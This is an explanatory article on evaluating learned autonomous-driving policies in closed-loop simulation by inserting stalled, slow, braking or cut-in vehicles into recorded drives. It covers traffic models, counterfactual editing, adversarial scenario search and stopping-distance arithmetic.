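# Testing a learned driving policy with hazards added to recorded drives, and what the results can show

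## Driving policies, recorded drives and simulated replay

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns a vehicle's observations into a planned path or a control command. Developers test these policies on roads and in simulation. One kind of simulated test starts from a log, a recording of a real drive containing the positions, speeds and sizes of the road users, the map, and sometimes camera and laser-scanner data. The evaluator adds a hazard to the log, such as a car stalled in the lane, and runs the altered scene with the policy controlling one vehicle, called the ego vehicle.

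### What a driving policy receives and produces

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early driving policy from the driverless-car company Waymo. Its input is a stack of top-down images centred on the ego vehicle. These show the road map, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the ego vehicle's outline, its recent positions as a trail of dots, and the recent positions of other road users as rectangles. A neural network turns these images into a series of future positions, each with a heading and a speed, and a separate controller converts that path into steering and braking. Other policies output acceleration and steering directly, and some go from camera images straight to the controls.

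Imitation learning trains a policy to copy human drivers. The training program shows the network a recorded moment, compares the network's predicted path with the path the driver took, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million such examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that copying alone was not enough. Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so the data held few examples of recovering from drift, and it held no real collisions. To create such situations, they shifted the ego vehicle by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees in the middle of a recorded path, then fitted a smooth return to the original route. They also added a penalty for any predicted overlap with another road user.

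Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error in simulation. The policy acts, the simulator returns a reward, and the training program makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Waymax*, a paper on a simulator that runs on recorded drives. Their reward was minus one for each step in collision, minus one for each step off the road, and zero otherwise, with no term for speed or comfort. The resulting policies covered, on average, about 1.8 to 2.2 times the distance the recorded vehicle covered on the same route. This matters for hazard tests because a vehicle that approaches a hazard faster needs more distance to stop. *V-Max* (2025) extends Waymax into a research framework for this kind of training, with a choice of reward functions.

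### What a log contains

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a public collection of logs and the default source of scenes for Waymax. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. It contains about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in all, from six American cities. They cut the segments into 9.1-second scenes, each with 91 snapshots at ten per second. For every road user, each snapshot holds a bounding box (centre position, heading, length, width and height), a velocity, and a flag for moments when the sensors had no valid measurement, for example because a truck blocked the view. The map includes lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, and the log records the traffic signals and the lanes they control.

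Users of the dataset usually treat the first second of a scene as history and the other eight as the future. *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on predicting the motion of road users, counts 1.1 million such nine-second windows. So in simulation the policy drives for eight seconds, or 80 steps. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 120 metres in that time, so a hazard test has to fit the approach, response and outcome into a short stretch of road.

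These tracks are cleaner than those a car computes while driving, because Waymo's software made them after the drive, using frames from before and after each moment to locate every object. Ettinger and colleagues present this as a strength, because it lets researchers study behaviour without having to deal with sensor noise. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that this kind of smoothing suppresses abrupt braking and other discontinuities. They filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023, compared their motion with the motion in the dataset, and found that the dataset under-represents short following distances and sharp decelerations. The comparison cannot establish that smoothing is the cause, because the taxis' software had changed by 2023, while the dataset's 103,354 segments have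 stayed the same since 2021, and the helicopter followed traffic in only one metropolitan area. Even so, an evaluator who wants hard braking in a test may not find much of it in these logs.

Because the logs record the world as boxes and lines, a simulator that runs on them can give a policy little more than object positions. Waymax is one such simulator. Fu and colleagues left out sensor simulation on purpose because they regard behaviour as the main difficulty in building a driving policy. Other simulators, such as CARLA, render images. If a policy that receives object positions hits the stalled car, the crash suggests a planning failure, because the car was in the policy's input from the moment it came within range. A policy that receives images may also crash because it never detected the car.

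### One step of a closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the ego vehicle, which changes what the policy observes next. Waymax sets up the scene from the first second of the log and then repeats the following cycle every tenth of a second.

1. *Observe.* The simulator converts the positions of the other road users into the ego vehicle's frame of reference, thins out the map points by distance, and passes the result to the policy.
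2. *Act.* The policy returns either a displacement (so far forward, so far sideways, so much rotation) or an acceleration and a steering curvature.
3. *Move the ego vehicle.* A motion model computes the new position, heading and speed from that action.
4. *Move everyone else.* In the same step, the other road users advance by whatever rule the evaluator has chosen for them.
5. *Check for collisions.* The simulator looks at the scene from above and records a collision if the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps any other rectangle at that instant.

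A displacement action can specify a movement that no car could make. Waymax flags accelerations above 6 m/s² and curvatures above 0.3 per metre, but it does not stop the run. Fu and colleagues set these limits from roughly the largest values in the logs. One of their imitation policies, which chose from a fixed menu of displacements, exceeded them in 66% of episodes. In a hazard test, such a policy could be credited with a stop that the car's brakes could not produce. Actions specified as acceleration and steering stay within the limits by construction.

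The collision check is crude but adequate. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, two vehicles get 1.5 metres closer between checks, much less than a car's length, so the check will not miss a rear-end collision. However, it does not measure severity or fault, and it counts a graze the same as a crash at full speed. It also reports some false collisions. When Fu and colleagues made the ego vehicle repeat its own recorded drive, the simulator still reported collisions in 0.6 to 0.7% of episodes, which they attribute to noise in the boxes and the logged data.

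### Why open-loop scores can mislead

An open-loop test scores the policy's predictions without letting them move the vehicle. At each moment, the policy receives the recorded situation, and the evaluator measures how far its prediction is from what the recorded driver did. This takes little compute and needs no model of traffic. But the next situation always comes from the recording, whatever the policy predicted, so the test cannot show the consequences of a mistake.

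Suppose policy A plans each step two centimetres too far to the left and never corrects the error, while policy B errs by ten centimetres in either direction but steers back towards the lane centre. Policy A scores much better in the open-loop comparison. Over 80 closed-loop steps, however, its error adds up to 1.6 metres, enough to put part of the car in the next lane, while policy B stays in its lane.

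Bansal and colleagues describe a subtler reason why open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ. The policy's input includes the ego vehicle's own recent motion, and in a recording, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down. A network can therefore learn to continue a deceleration that has begun and ignore the sign. It scores very well in open loop because the recorded history always contains the human driver's braking. In closed loop, the history comes from the network's own driving, so no deceleration begins and the car runs the sign. To keep the network from relying on past motion, Bansal and colleagues hid it in half of the training examples.

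A policy can also lose points for safe driving, for example if it passes a parked van on a different but equally safe line from the one in the recording. Distance from the recorded path is a poor guide to safety even in closed-loop runs, where the policy does the driving. In closed-loop runs by Fu and colleagues, a motion-prediction model adapted for planning was on average 2.4 metres from the recorded positions and collided in 10.7% of episodes, while an imitation policy was on average 6.3 metres away and collided in 5.8%.

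Open-loop scoring has a more basic defect when the evaluator has added a hazard, such as a stalled car, to the recording. The recorded driver never met the car and drove straight through the place where it now stands, so the recording contains no correct response to compare with the policy's.

### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

In step four of the cycle, the other road users can either repeat their recorded motion or react to the ego vehicle. Repeating the recording, called log playback, keeps their behaviour realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays near its recorded path, but an added hazard is meant to make it leave that path. If the ego vehicle brakes for an added stalled car, the car behind will keep going as it did in the recording, when the road was clear, and run into it. Reactive traffic avoids that false collision, but it may also avoid collisions that the policy's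 bad driving would otherwise have caused. Choosing one method over the other can change a policy's collision rate severalfold. An evaluator can also mix the two. Waymo's *Multi-agent Simulation*, a tutorial for Waymax, builds a single scene in which some vehicles react, one holds a constant 5 m/s and others follow the log.

The reactive vehicles that come with Waymax use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. In the simplified form that they use for their simulations, it consists of two lines:

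acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d / s)²]

d = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) / (2 × √(a × b))

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the vehicle's present speed, and v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road.
- s is the actual gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper, and d is the gap the formula aims for.
- Δv is the closing speed, positive when the gap is shrinking.
- s₀ is the gap at a standstill, and T is the time headway, the number of seconds by which the vehicle follows the one ahead.
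- a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable deceleration, and δ determines how quickly acceleration fades as v nears v₀.

The first two terms in the square brackets move the vehicle towards its chosen speed. The last term counteracts this and grows with the square of the shortfall in the gap.

Waymo's *waymax.agents*, the documentation of Waymax's traffic models, gives the default settings v₀ = 30 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 2 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and δ = 4. With these settings, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s with a stationary car 40 metres ahead would brake firmly. The closing speed is 15 m/s, so the target gap d is 2 + 30 + 225/5.66, or about 71.8 metres, and the acceleration is 2 × [1 − 0.06 − (71.8/40)²], or about −4.6 m/s². If the car ahead were also moving at 15 m/s, the last term of d would be zero, the target gap would be 32 metres, and the vehicle would speed up gently at 0.6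 m/s².

The result depends on the settings as well as the formula. With the typical values that Treiber and colleagues list for freeway traffic, the same approach to a stationary car gives about −6.8 m/s². Two tests described as using "IDM traffic" may therefore contain vehicles that drive rather differently. Waymax's default chosen speed is 30 m/s (108 km/h), which is too high for a city street, so an evaluator may want to lower it. In Waymax, IDM vehicles keep to their recorded path and change only their speed, so they do not steer around obstacles.

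### Why evaluators add hazards

Ettinger and colleagues note that vehicles usually go straight at a constant speed, so they selected scenes with merges, unprotected turns, close passes and high accelerations from a far larger body of recordings. Even so, the people and vehicles involved handled most of the selected scenes without trouble. A policy can drive thousands of such scenes without needing to brake hard, so a low collision rate on unedited logs is little evidence of how it would respond to a car that has broken down in its lane.

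Staging the breakdown on a public road would put people at risk, and a test track limits the number of repetitions. Simulated tests endanger no one and can be repeated quickly. Fu and colleagues report that they could replay all 44,000 evaluation scenes in under two minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. Running a learned policy adds computing time, but an evaluator can still place the same stalled car 20, 40 or 60 metres ahead in thousands of streets and find the distance at which the policy begins to fail.

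## How a recorded drive is turned into a hazard test

Adding a stalled car to a recording changes one fact about a drive that already happened. Researchers often call the altered scene "counterfactual", which has a narrower meaning than "invented". That meaning determines which comparison can show that the hazard caused a crash.

### What "counterfactual" means

A counterfactual question asks how an event that happened would have gone if one stated thing had been different and everything unaffected by that change had stayed the same. An example is "Would this car have hit this van if the van had braked two seconds earlier?" The question "How often do cars hit vans that brake suddenly?" is not counterfactual because it concerns a whole class of events, and an evaluator can answer it with any fair sample of them. An evaluator who tests a policy on an invented street with invented traffic may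 learn a good deal about it, but has no actual drive to compare the result with.

Evaluators can alter a recorded or reconstructed drive in two ways. They can change the events to learn how the policy being tested would cope if, say, the car ahead braked. They can also replace the driver and keep the events the same, to learn whether a different driver would have come through them safely. Waymo did this when it put its software in the place of human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes.

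Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, change the world. Their policy merges onto a simulated motorway. At a given moment they copy the whole scene, replace the behaviour of one nearby vehicle with a fixed acceleration of −2, 0 or +2 m/s², and let the copy run for one second with the policy unchanged. With K nearby vehicles and M replacement behaviours, this gives K × M altered worlds, and they compute the share that end in a collision:

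P = (altered worlds with a collision) / (K × M)

If P exceeds a chosen threshold, a simple lane-following controller drives instead. The check reduced collisions for a policy that still crashed in 48% of episodes after training. The check is mild, because an acceleration of 2 m/s² moves a vehicle only one metre from where it would otherwise have been after a second. Hart and Knoll also measure how far the ego vehicle's motion shifts between the altered and unaltered worlds. This usefully supplements a collision count, because a policy that drives exactly as before when the car ahead brakes has not responded to the braking, even if no crash follows.

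In the original recording, a human drove and met no hazard, while in the hazard test the policy drives the edited log, which has a hazard added. If the policy crashes, the hazard may be the cause, but the policy might have crashed on that street anyway. To isolate the effect of the hazard, the evaluator also has to run the same policy, with the same settings, on the original log. This run is called the unedited twin, and it differs from the hazard test only in the hazard and its consequences.

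### The causal recipe, and the step that an edited log skips

Hart and Knoll trace counterfactual reasoning to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His recipe for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. *Infer* the background conditions from what happened. These are facts that shaped the event but do not appear in the record, such as how attentive a driver was.
2. *Intervene* by setting one thing to a new value, regardless of what had caused the old value.
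3. *Predict* the outcome by running the event again with the new value and the inferred background.

In symbols, the probability of an outcome y is

P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) × [Yₓ(u) = y]

Here e is the evidence (the log), u is one possible set of background conditions, x is the new value, and Yₓ(u) is the outcome that follows from x under those conditions. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every u that could have produced the log.

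Suppose a car is following 12 metres behind the ego vehicle, both travelling at 15 m/s, and the evaluator adds a stalled car that forces the ego vehicle to brake. Whether the follower stops in time depends on whether its driver was watching the road. Nothing in the recording required that driver to react, so it fits a distracted driver about as well as an attentive one. To answer the counterfactual fully, the evaluator would weigh both possibilities.

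An evaluator who edits a log normally skips this inference and assumes an answer. With log playback, the following driver never notices the braking. With the Intelligent Driver Model, the driver responds at once, using the same settings as every other simulated vehicle. Hart and Knoll argue that they don't need to infer the probabilities because they can collect them directly in simulation. That is true for outcomes inside the simulator, but there the rules that move the other vehicles replace the unknown background, and running more simulations will not correct errors in those rules.

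An edited log does perform the intervention step, since the evaluator overwrites the recorded motion with new values, but the edit is often less clean than the recipe requires. If a car had broken down a minute before the scene begins, drivers would already have queued behind it or moved over. The edited log keeps the recorded traffic, which flowed freely through that spot, so the policy gets none of the warning that brake lights and swerving cars would give a real driver.

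Because the policy is a program, the evaluator can run the same program in the edited scene and does not have to guess what it would have done, whereas a human driver's actions would have to be guessed. Predictions about the rest of the scene are less reliable, because the ego vehicle's response to its controls depends on the motion model and everyone else's behaviour depends on the traffic model.

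### Editing an object-level log

For logs that hold boxes and a map, the editing procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a log and a moment. The ego vehicle should be travelling at the speed under study with a clear lane ahead. If a lead vehicle (the nearest one ahead in the same lane) stays between the ego vehicle and the hazard, the test mostly measures how well the policy follows that vehicle.
2. Place the hazard at a set distance along the ego vehicle's path. On a bend, a distance measured in a straight line would put it beside the road.
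3. Overwrite the hazard's position, heading and speed at every time step.
4. Set when the hazard appears and how it moves sideways.
5. Decide whether each of the other road users replays its motion, reacts or leaves the scene.
6. Reject the scene if it starts with the hazard overlapping something else, or if no real vehicle could move as the hazard does.

In pseudocode:

```
edit(log, t0, gap, speed, offset, t_show):
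    scene = copy(log)
    path  = recorded ego path, extended along the lane centre
    s[t0] = ego's distance along path at t0
            + gap + half the length of each car
    fill in s at all other steps from speed     # 0.1 s per step

    for each step t:
        point, direction   = path at distance s[t]
        hazard.position[t] = point shifted sideways by offset[t]
        hazard.heading[t]  = direction
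                             + atan2(sideways speed, speed[t])
        hazard.velocity[t] = change in position / 0.1
        hazard.valid[t]    = (t >= t_show)

    add hazard to scene
    for each other road user: replay, react or remove

    if hazard overlaps another box at t_show
       or leaves the road
       or exceeds the acceleration or curvature limit:
        reject scene
    return scene
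```

Several of these lines prevent mistakes that would not stop the simulation from running. Logs store the centre of each car's bounding box, but whether a car can stop in time depends on the gap between bumpers. Two cars 4.8 metres long need their centres 44.8 metres apart to leave a 40-metre gap. The recorded path can also be too short for the hazard. A car moving at 5 m/s covers only 40 metres in eight seconds, so to place a hazard 60 metres ahead, the evaluator has to extend the car's path along the map's lane centre.

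A hazard's position and velocity must agree. If the evaluator freezes a passing car in place but leaves its recorded velocity unchanged, the policy receives a stationary box with a stated speed of, say, 15 m/s and may plan to follow it. Many policies also use the last second of each road user's motion, so a stalled car has to be stationary in that history as well as in the future. A hazard that is marked as present only from halfway through the run appears suddenly, which is realistic only if something such as a parked truck or a bend had been blocking the view.

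A cut-in, where a vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane from the next one, needs a sideways movement that a car could make. One choice is to let the offset shrink from 3.5 metres to zero over three seconds along a smooth curve:

offset = 3.5 × (1 − 3u² + 2u³), with u = time / 3

The sideways speed then peaks at 1.75 m/s in the middle of the manoeuvre. At a forward speed of 15 m/s, the car's heading has to turn by almost 7 degrees at that point. Without the turn, the box slides sideways while facing straight ahead, a movement that is unlikely to appear in the policy's training data.

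Some recorded vehicles may also drive through the place where the stalled car now stands. Replaying their recorded motion would send them through the stalled car, while removing them would leave the road emptier and might make it easier to swerve into the next lane. Rejecting scenes that fail a check also tends to skew the sample toward open streets, because crowded roads have fewer free places for a new vehicle. An evaluator should therefore report how many scenes failed each check.

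### Building hazards or searching the logs for them

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, made edits of this kind by hand. They built a benchmark called interPlan from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives with its own closed-loop simulator. interPlan has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types: a construction zone, an accident site, jaywalking pedestrians, a parked vehicle to edge past, a parked vehicle to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. To create the obstacle scenes, they added cones, parked vehicles or stopped buses and left the ego vehicle's state as recorded.

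Some of these scenes need exceptions to the general procedure. At the accident sites, the boxes of the crashed cars overlap on purpose, so a blanket rule against overlap would reject the scene. The pedestrians start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, because with fixed timing a slow policy could arrive after they had crossed and never meet the hazard. They cross at places where a driver might expect it, such as bus stops, and start early enough to leave time to react. However, this trigger means that two policies may meet the pedestrian at different moments, with the surrounding traffic in different places.

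For the lane changes, Hallgarten and colleagues gave the ego vehicle a new destination that it could reach only by changing lanes, and placed extra vehicles around it at random. These vehicles are at most 33 metres apart in dense traffic and 100 metres apart in light traffic. Some simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive ones respond only once it has merged completely. Hallgarten and colleagues say they wanted varied and reasonable traffic more than realistic traffic.

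An alternative to adding hazards is to search a large collection of recordings for scenes that are already difficult. To see what this search would find, researchers used PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with a nearly perfect score on ordinary nuPlan scenes. They ran it on a standard test set and examined the 51 scenes in which it scored below 60%.

| What they found in the scene | Number of scenes |
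|---|---|
| The ego vehicle started too close to an obstacle or off the road | 13 |
| An object appeared suddenly and made a collision imminent | 7 |
| Simulated vehicles drove unsafely, for example through a red light | 8 |
| The planner failed at something basic, such as leaving a stop line | 13 |
| The ego vehicle hit a pedestrian | 6 |
| The ego vehicle collided during a merge | 4 |

Of the 51 low scores, 28 had little to do with the planner. Twenty were simulation failures (the bad starts and sudden objects), and eight involved unsafe simulated traffic. The ten remaining collisions may not have been the planner's fault either, because pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, and the simulated cars ignore vehicles in the neighbouring lane even where the two lanes are about to merge. The planner was clearly at fault in the other 13 scenes, which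 Hallgarten and colleagues consider too basic to be of interest.

The comparison used one planner, one threshold and one test set, and it was part of the case for a hand-built benchmark. A weaker planner would have failed in more scenes, and some of those might have been worth keeping. But the 28 faulty scenes show the risk of ranking recordings by score alone, since someone must look at a low-scoring scene to confirm that it contains a hazard. Building scenes by hand removes the bad starts, and the edited scenes are much harder for PDM-Closed, whose score falls from 92% to 42%. Some of the simulator's weaknesses remain, however, because the lane changes in interPlan still use variants of the same traffic model.

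### Edits written by language models

Experts had to design each interPlan scene, which limits the number of scenes. Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) used a language model for this work in *AGENTS-LLM*. The model receives a text description of the scene, which lists each road user's type, centre, heading, width, length, velocity and lane, and gives each lane as a list of points five metres apart. It also receives an instruction in plain English, for example to add a parked vehicle about 21.4 metres ahead and slightly left of the lane centre. It returns the new objects in a format that interPlan accepts. In some versions, the model can call a function that computes a point along a lane. In others, a second model rates the result for realism, consistency and agreement with the instruction, and sends it back if the average is below 4 out of 5.

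Yao and colleagues used this method to recreate 50 of interPlan's hand-made scenes with three models from 2024. In a single pass without the function or the checker, GPT-4o made 5 errors, Gemini 1.5 Flash made 15 and Llama 3.1 70B made 16. More than half were position errors, such as a vehicle at the wrong distance or off the road. In the rest, the model ignored the lane's direction or made a reasoning mistake, such as stacking two cars. Newer models may well do better, but position errors deserve particular attention in a hazard test. A scene with a stalled car ten metres too close is still valid and will run without an error message, so the evaluator will record the resulting crash as a failure at the intended distance.

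Nine researchers also compared pairs of scenes without knowing who or what had made them. Over 5,760 comparisons, GPT-4o's scenes received an Elo rating of 1039, nearly the same as the 1042 for hand-made scenes. However, the researchers compared still images from above, so the ratings reflect a scene's layout but not its timing. The language model selects for how well a scene matches the instruction, so whether the hazard is difficult or fair depends on what the person asked for.

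Motion is harder for a language model to write than layout. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to compute motion, so the language model writes no coordinates. It first converts the recorded scenario into SUMO's format. The language model then changes a vehicle's route, gives it one of six driving styles, or adds or removes vehicles, and SUMO simulates the result. The language model can also move the ego vehicle's destination, which does not require SUMO.

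On 200 base scenarios, at least 94% of the edits of each type were physically valid. The figure was 31% for an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, in which the language model wrote raw coordinates. The difference supports using a speed profile or a vehicle model to generate the hazard's positions. However, this gives the evaluator somewhat less control, because editing a route or a driving style does not fix where the vehicle will be at a given moment.

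A physically valid edit can still make an unfair test. For example, a car can change lanes two metres in front of the ego vehicle without breaking the laws of motion. The other vehicles in PlannerForge also do not react to the ego vehicle, so they will not brake for it. An evaluator who pooled the collision counts for different types of edit would attribute too many crashes to added traffic. Adding or removing vehicles led to 58 new collisions, but just moving the ego vehicle's destination led to 45, which occurred on a new route through the original traffic.

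### Edits found by searching for a collision

Another approach starts from the desired outcome, a crash, and uses a program to search for traffic that produces it. Rempe, Philion and colleagues describe such a program, STRIVE, in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). STRIVE takes eight-second scenes from nuScenes, another public collection of recorded drives, keeps the first two seconds fixed and alters the remaining six.

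STRIVE uses a traffic model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The model represents each vehicle's future motion as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and can turn that vector back into a path. STRIVE first finds the latent vectors that reproduce the recorded scene. It then repeatedly changes the vectors a little, turns them into paths, runs the planner among the altered vehicles, and scores the result, using each score to choose the next change. This takes six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles. The planner can be closed software because STRIVE calculates the changes using an approximation of the planner inside the traffic model.

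The program tries to make the following total as small as possible:

total = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

- L_adv is the squared distance between the planner's vehicle and the others, with most of the weight on the vehicle and moment that come closest to a collision.
- L_prior grows as the motion becomes less likely according to the traffic model.
- L_init grows as the scene departs from the recording.
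- L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road.

STRIVE first finds latent vectors that make its traffic model reproduce the recording. This is close to the inference that simply editing a log skips, but the vectors are settings of the traffic model and need not correspond to anything in a driver's mind. STRIVE may then change the motion of every vehicle in the scene, so the result does not show the effect of one specified change.

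Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, stay closer to the definition of a counterfactual. They take a safe recorded scene and alter one vehicle, whose caution they believe prevented a crash. To choose it, they look at where each vehicle's recorded path came closest to the ego vehicle's. For crossing paths, the score is

score = relative speed / (difference in arrival time + 0.5)

A vehicle that reached the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle, with a relative speed of 10 m/s, scores 5. A vehicle with the same relative speed that arrived 4.5 seconds after the ego vehicle scores 2. A generative traffic model then steers the chosen vehicle towards the crossing point and reduces the time between its arrival and the ego vehicle's, while the other vehicles adapt.

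Jing and colleagues call the chosen vehicle "causally critical", but the score measures how close the recorded encounter came to a collision, not what would happen if each vehicle in turn behaved differently. Their comparison modestly supports choosing the vehicle this way. Over 100 scenes, the method caused collisions in 11.0% of cases, compared with 10.0% when they picked the vehicle at random, a difference of about one scene. The clearer benefit was smaller edits, with vehicles ending up an average of 0.72 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 1.02 metres under random choice.

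#### What a search selects for

A search finds scenes that expose the weaknesses of the planner it runs against. STRIVE made a rule-based planner collide in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% in the same scenes before editing. This planner could not change lanes, and head-on collisions were the most common type found. Such scenes are useful to the planner's developer, but they would be a poor basis for comparing it with another planner because the search chose them for this planner's faults.

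The collision rate from a search does not estimate how often a planner crashes. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much the rate depends on the search method. For each of three starting positions, they kept the planner and map the same and varied only one other driver's intended destination. They ran 75 simulations from each position with destinations spread evenly over the road ahead, and another 75 with destinations chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial.

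| Starting position of the other car | Collisions, evenly spread destinations | Collisions, Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| Front right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

The evenly spread trials revealed no problem with a car in front, although the planner was likely to hit that car if it braked. A search can also test only the behaviours that its settings can express. For example, Mondelli and colleagues point out that a choice of destination cannot represent a driver who is drunk, distracted or panicking.

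#### How STRIVE checks plausibility and solvability

STRIVE has two safeguards against unrealistic traffic. A bicycle model, which treats a car as one front and one rear wheel, turns accelerations into motion, so no vehicle can slide sideways. The traffic model penalises motion that would be unusual for real drivers. With both safeguards, the attacking vehicle accelerated about half as hard as with the bicycle model alone (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the road less often (10.8% against 16.5% of scenes).

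Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce a collision under the full penalty for unusual behaviour, because the traffic model had learned from recordings without collisions and assigned collisions a very low probability. They therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was about to hit the planner. That vehicle only has to move in a way that a car could, while the surrounding traffic still has to behave normally.

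After each crash, STRIVE runs a second search to check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. This search keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and looks for a different ego path that avoids every collision and remains plausible under the traffic model. If there is no such path, Rempe and colleagues discard the scene. The search found a path for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions. Collisions from behind were the least likely to have one, often because the following driver was at fault. CounterScene can also produce crashes of this kind. In two of the five scenes that Jing and colleagues illustrate, the altered vehicle drives into the back of the ego vehicle. Counting such crashes as failures would blame the policy for another driver's mistake.

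STRIVE's check is valuable, but the second search can use the attacker's entire future path, including a swerve that has not yet begun. It may therefore find an escape that requires the ego vehicle to brake before there is any sign of danger. Such an escape shows that a safe path existed, but a driver who had to notice the hazard and then react might not have been able to take it.

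## Stalled, slow, braking and cut-in vehicles: when a collision can be avoided

Whether a collision was avoidable depends on the reaction time and braking limit that the evaluator states. Given those two numbers, simple arithmetic can show whether a driver who first had to notice the vehicle in the way could still have avoided hitting it.

In this example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after the hazard becomes noticeable and then slows at 6 m/s². The minimum gap is the shortest bumper-to-bumper distance from which this driver can avoid contact by braking alone. It is 48.3 metres for a stalled car, 30.0 metres for a car moving at 5 m/s, 23.3 metres for a lead vehicle that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², and 5.8 metres for a car that cuts in at 15 m/s.

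### Where the four hazards come from

Crash researchers and regulators classified these situations long before anyone edited recorded drives. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's typology of pre-crash scenarios groups crashes by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, with separate types for a lead vehicle that has stopped, is moving slowly or is slowing down, and for a vehicle that changes lanes. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests automatic braking against a target car that is stationary, moving slowly or braking.

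In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in six simulated scenarios that draw on the American typology. The ego vehicle travels at 50 mph and starts 60 or 230 metres behind a lead vehicle. In four scenarios, the lead vehicle holds 30 mph, speeds up, slows down or brakes to a stop. In the fifth, another car cuts in, and in the sixth, the nearer of two lead vehicles moves out of the lane.

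*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians. Its three critical cases are a cut-in, a sudden deceleration of the vehicle ahead, and a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane. A separate, stricter rule requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. The manufacturer therefore has to limit the system's speed according to how far away its sensors can detect an obstacle.

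These categories are the kinds of situation worth testing. The difficulty of a test depends on the speeds, gaps and braking rates the evaluator chooses.

### Stalled and slow vehicles

To pass a stalled-car test, the policy must detect that a vehicle in its own lane is not moving, then stop, or change lanes if there is room. A car parked at the roadside is also represented as a box with zero speed, and may differ from a stalled car only in being a metre or two to the side.

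During the 0.75-second delay, the ego vehicle covers 20 × 0.75 = 15 metres. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² then takes 3.33 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, which adds 33.3 metres. In general, with v for the ego vehicle's speed, τ for the delay and b for its deceleration:

minimum gap = v × τ + v² / (2 × b)

The second term grows with the square of the speed, so the minimum gap rises from 15.8 metres at 10 m/s to 97.5 metres at 30 m/s. A policy that approaches at 22 m/s instead of 20 needs another 8.5 metres, which makes the same edited log harder for a faster policy.

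Real brakes also take time to reach full force. In one of the driver models in Regulation 157, deceleration builds at 12.65 m/s³, so it takes almost half a second to reach 6 m/s². This delay increases the minimum gap for the stalled car by 4.7 metres, to 53.0 metres. An evaluator whose simulator applies full braking instantly should allow for the delay before applying the results to a real car.

Steering can reduce the distance needed to avoid a collision. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant 4 m/s² shifts two metres in one second, enough to clear most of the width of an obstacle centred in the lane. Including the 0.75-second delay, the ego vehicle travels 35 metres during this manoeuvre, compared with 48.3 metres for a stop. A cruise controller that can only brake may therefore be unable to avoid a stalled car 40 metres ahead, while a policy that can steer may avoid it if the adjacent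 lane is empty.

A cut-out is a stalled-car test in which the lead vehicle hides the stalled car and then moves aside. The driver's reaction delay begins only when the stalled car comes into view. If the simulator passes object positions to the policy, the evaluator has to mark the stalled car as absent until that moment. Otherwise the policy can respond to the car before a driver could see it.

A slow vehicle requires less braking because the ego vehicle has only to match its speed. What matters is the closing speed, here 20 − 5 = 15 m/s. Writing w for the closing speed, the formula becomes

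minimum gap = w × τ + w² / (2 × b)

The result is 11.25 + 18.75 = 30.0 metres. The stalled car is the special case in which the closing speed equals the ego vehicle's speed. To do well, the policy has to estimate the other vehicle's speed as well as its position. A policy that assumes the slow car is stationary will avoid it but brake much harder than necessary, and may surprise the driver behind.

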